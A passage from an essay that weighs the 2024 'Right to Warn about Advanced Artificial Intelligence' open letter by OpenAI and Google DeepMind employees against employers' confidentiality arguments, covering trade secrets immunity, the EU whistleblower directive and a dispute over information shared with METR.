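In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to answer this argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

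1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", in the words quoted by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

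The employer's argument mostly fails against the first three. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work, so security does not require a general ban on criticism like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements. Regulators can receive secret information without publishing it, as they already do in the nuclear industry. US trade secrets law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. As with other American protections, this immunity does not clearly cover reports of dangers that are legal.

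The fourth principle is harder to defend, because the employee decides whether the other processes have failed. A company may have investigated a concern and reasonably rejected it, while the employee sees only the rejection. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, which reduces the problem but does not settle who judges the outcome. The EU directive is clearer because it sets deadlines and makes an exception for imminent danger. A similar rule for AI could also require employees to leave out technical details that would help an attacker, unless the warning would make no sense without them.

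OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to the company's anonymous reporting line. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI had withheld their names, which is consistent with fear of retaliation. But Neel Nanda signed openly while working at Google DeepMind, and AIWI reports that he still leads a research team there.

The confidentiality argument also has limits in the case of the three OpenAI employees. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, so giving METR information was not automatically a leak. Korbak could still have shared more than OpenAI had agreed to, and the company would then have had a legitimate complaint. It could have told him in writing which rule he had broken and with which document, and let an independent person check the evidence in confidence, without revealing any secret to the public.
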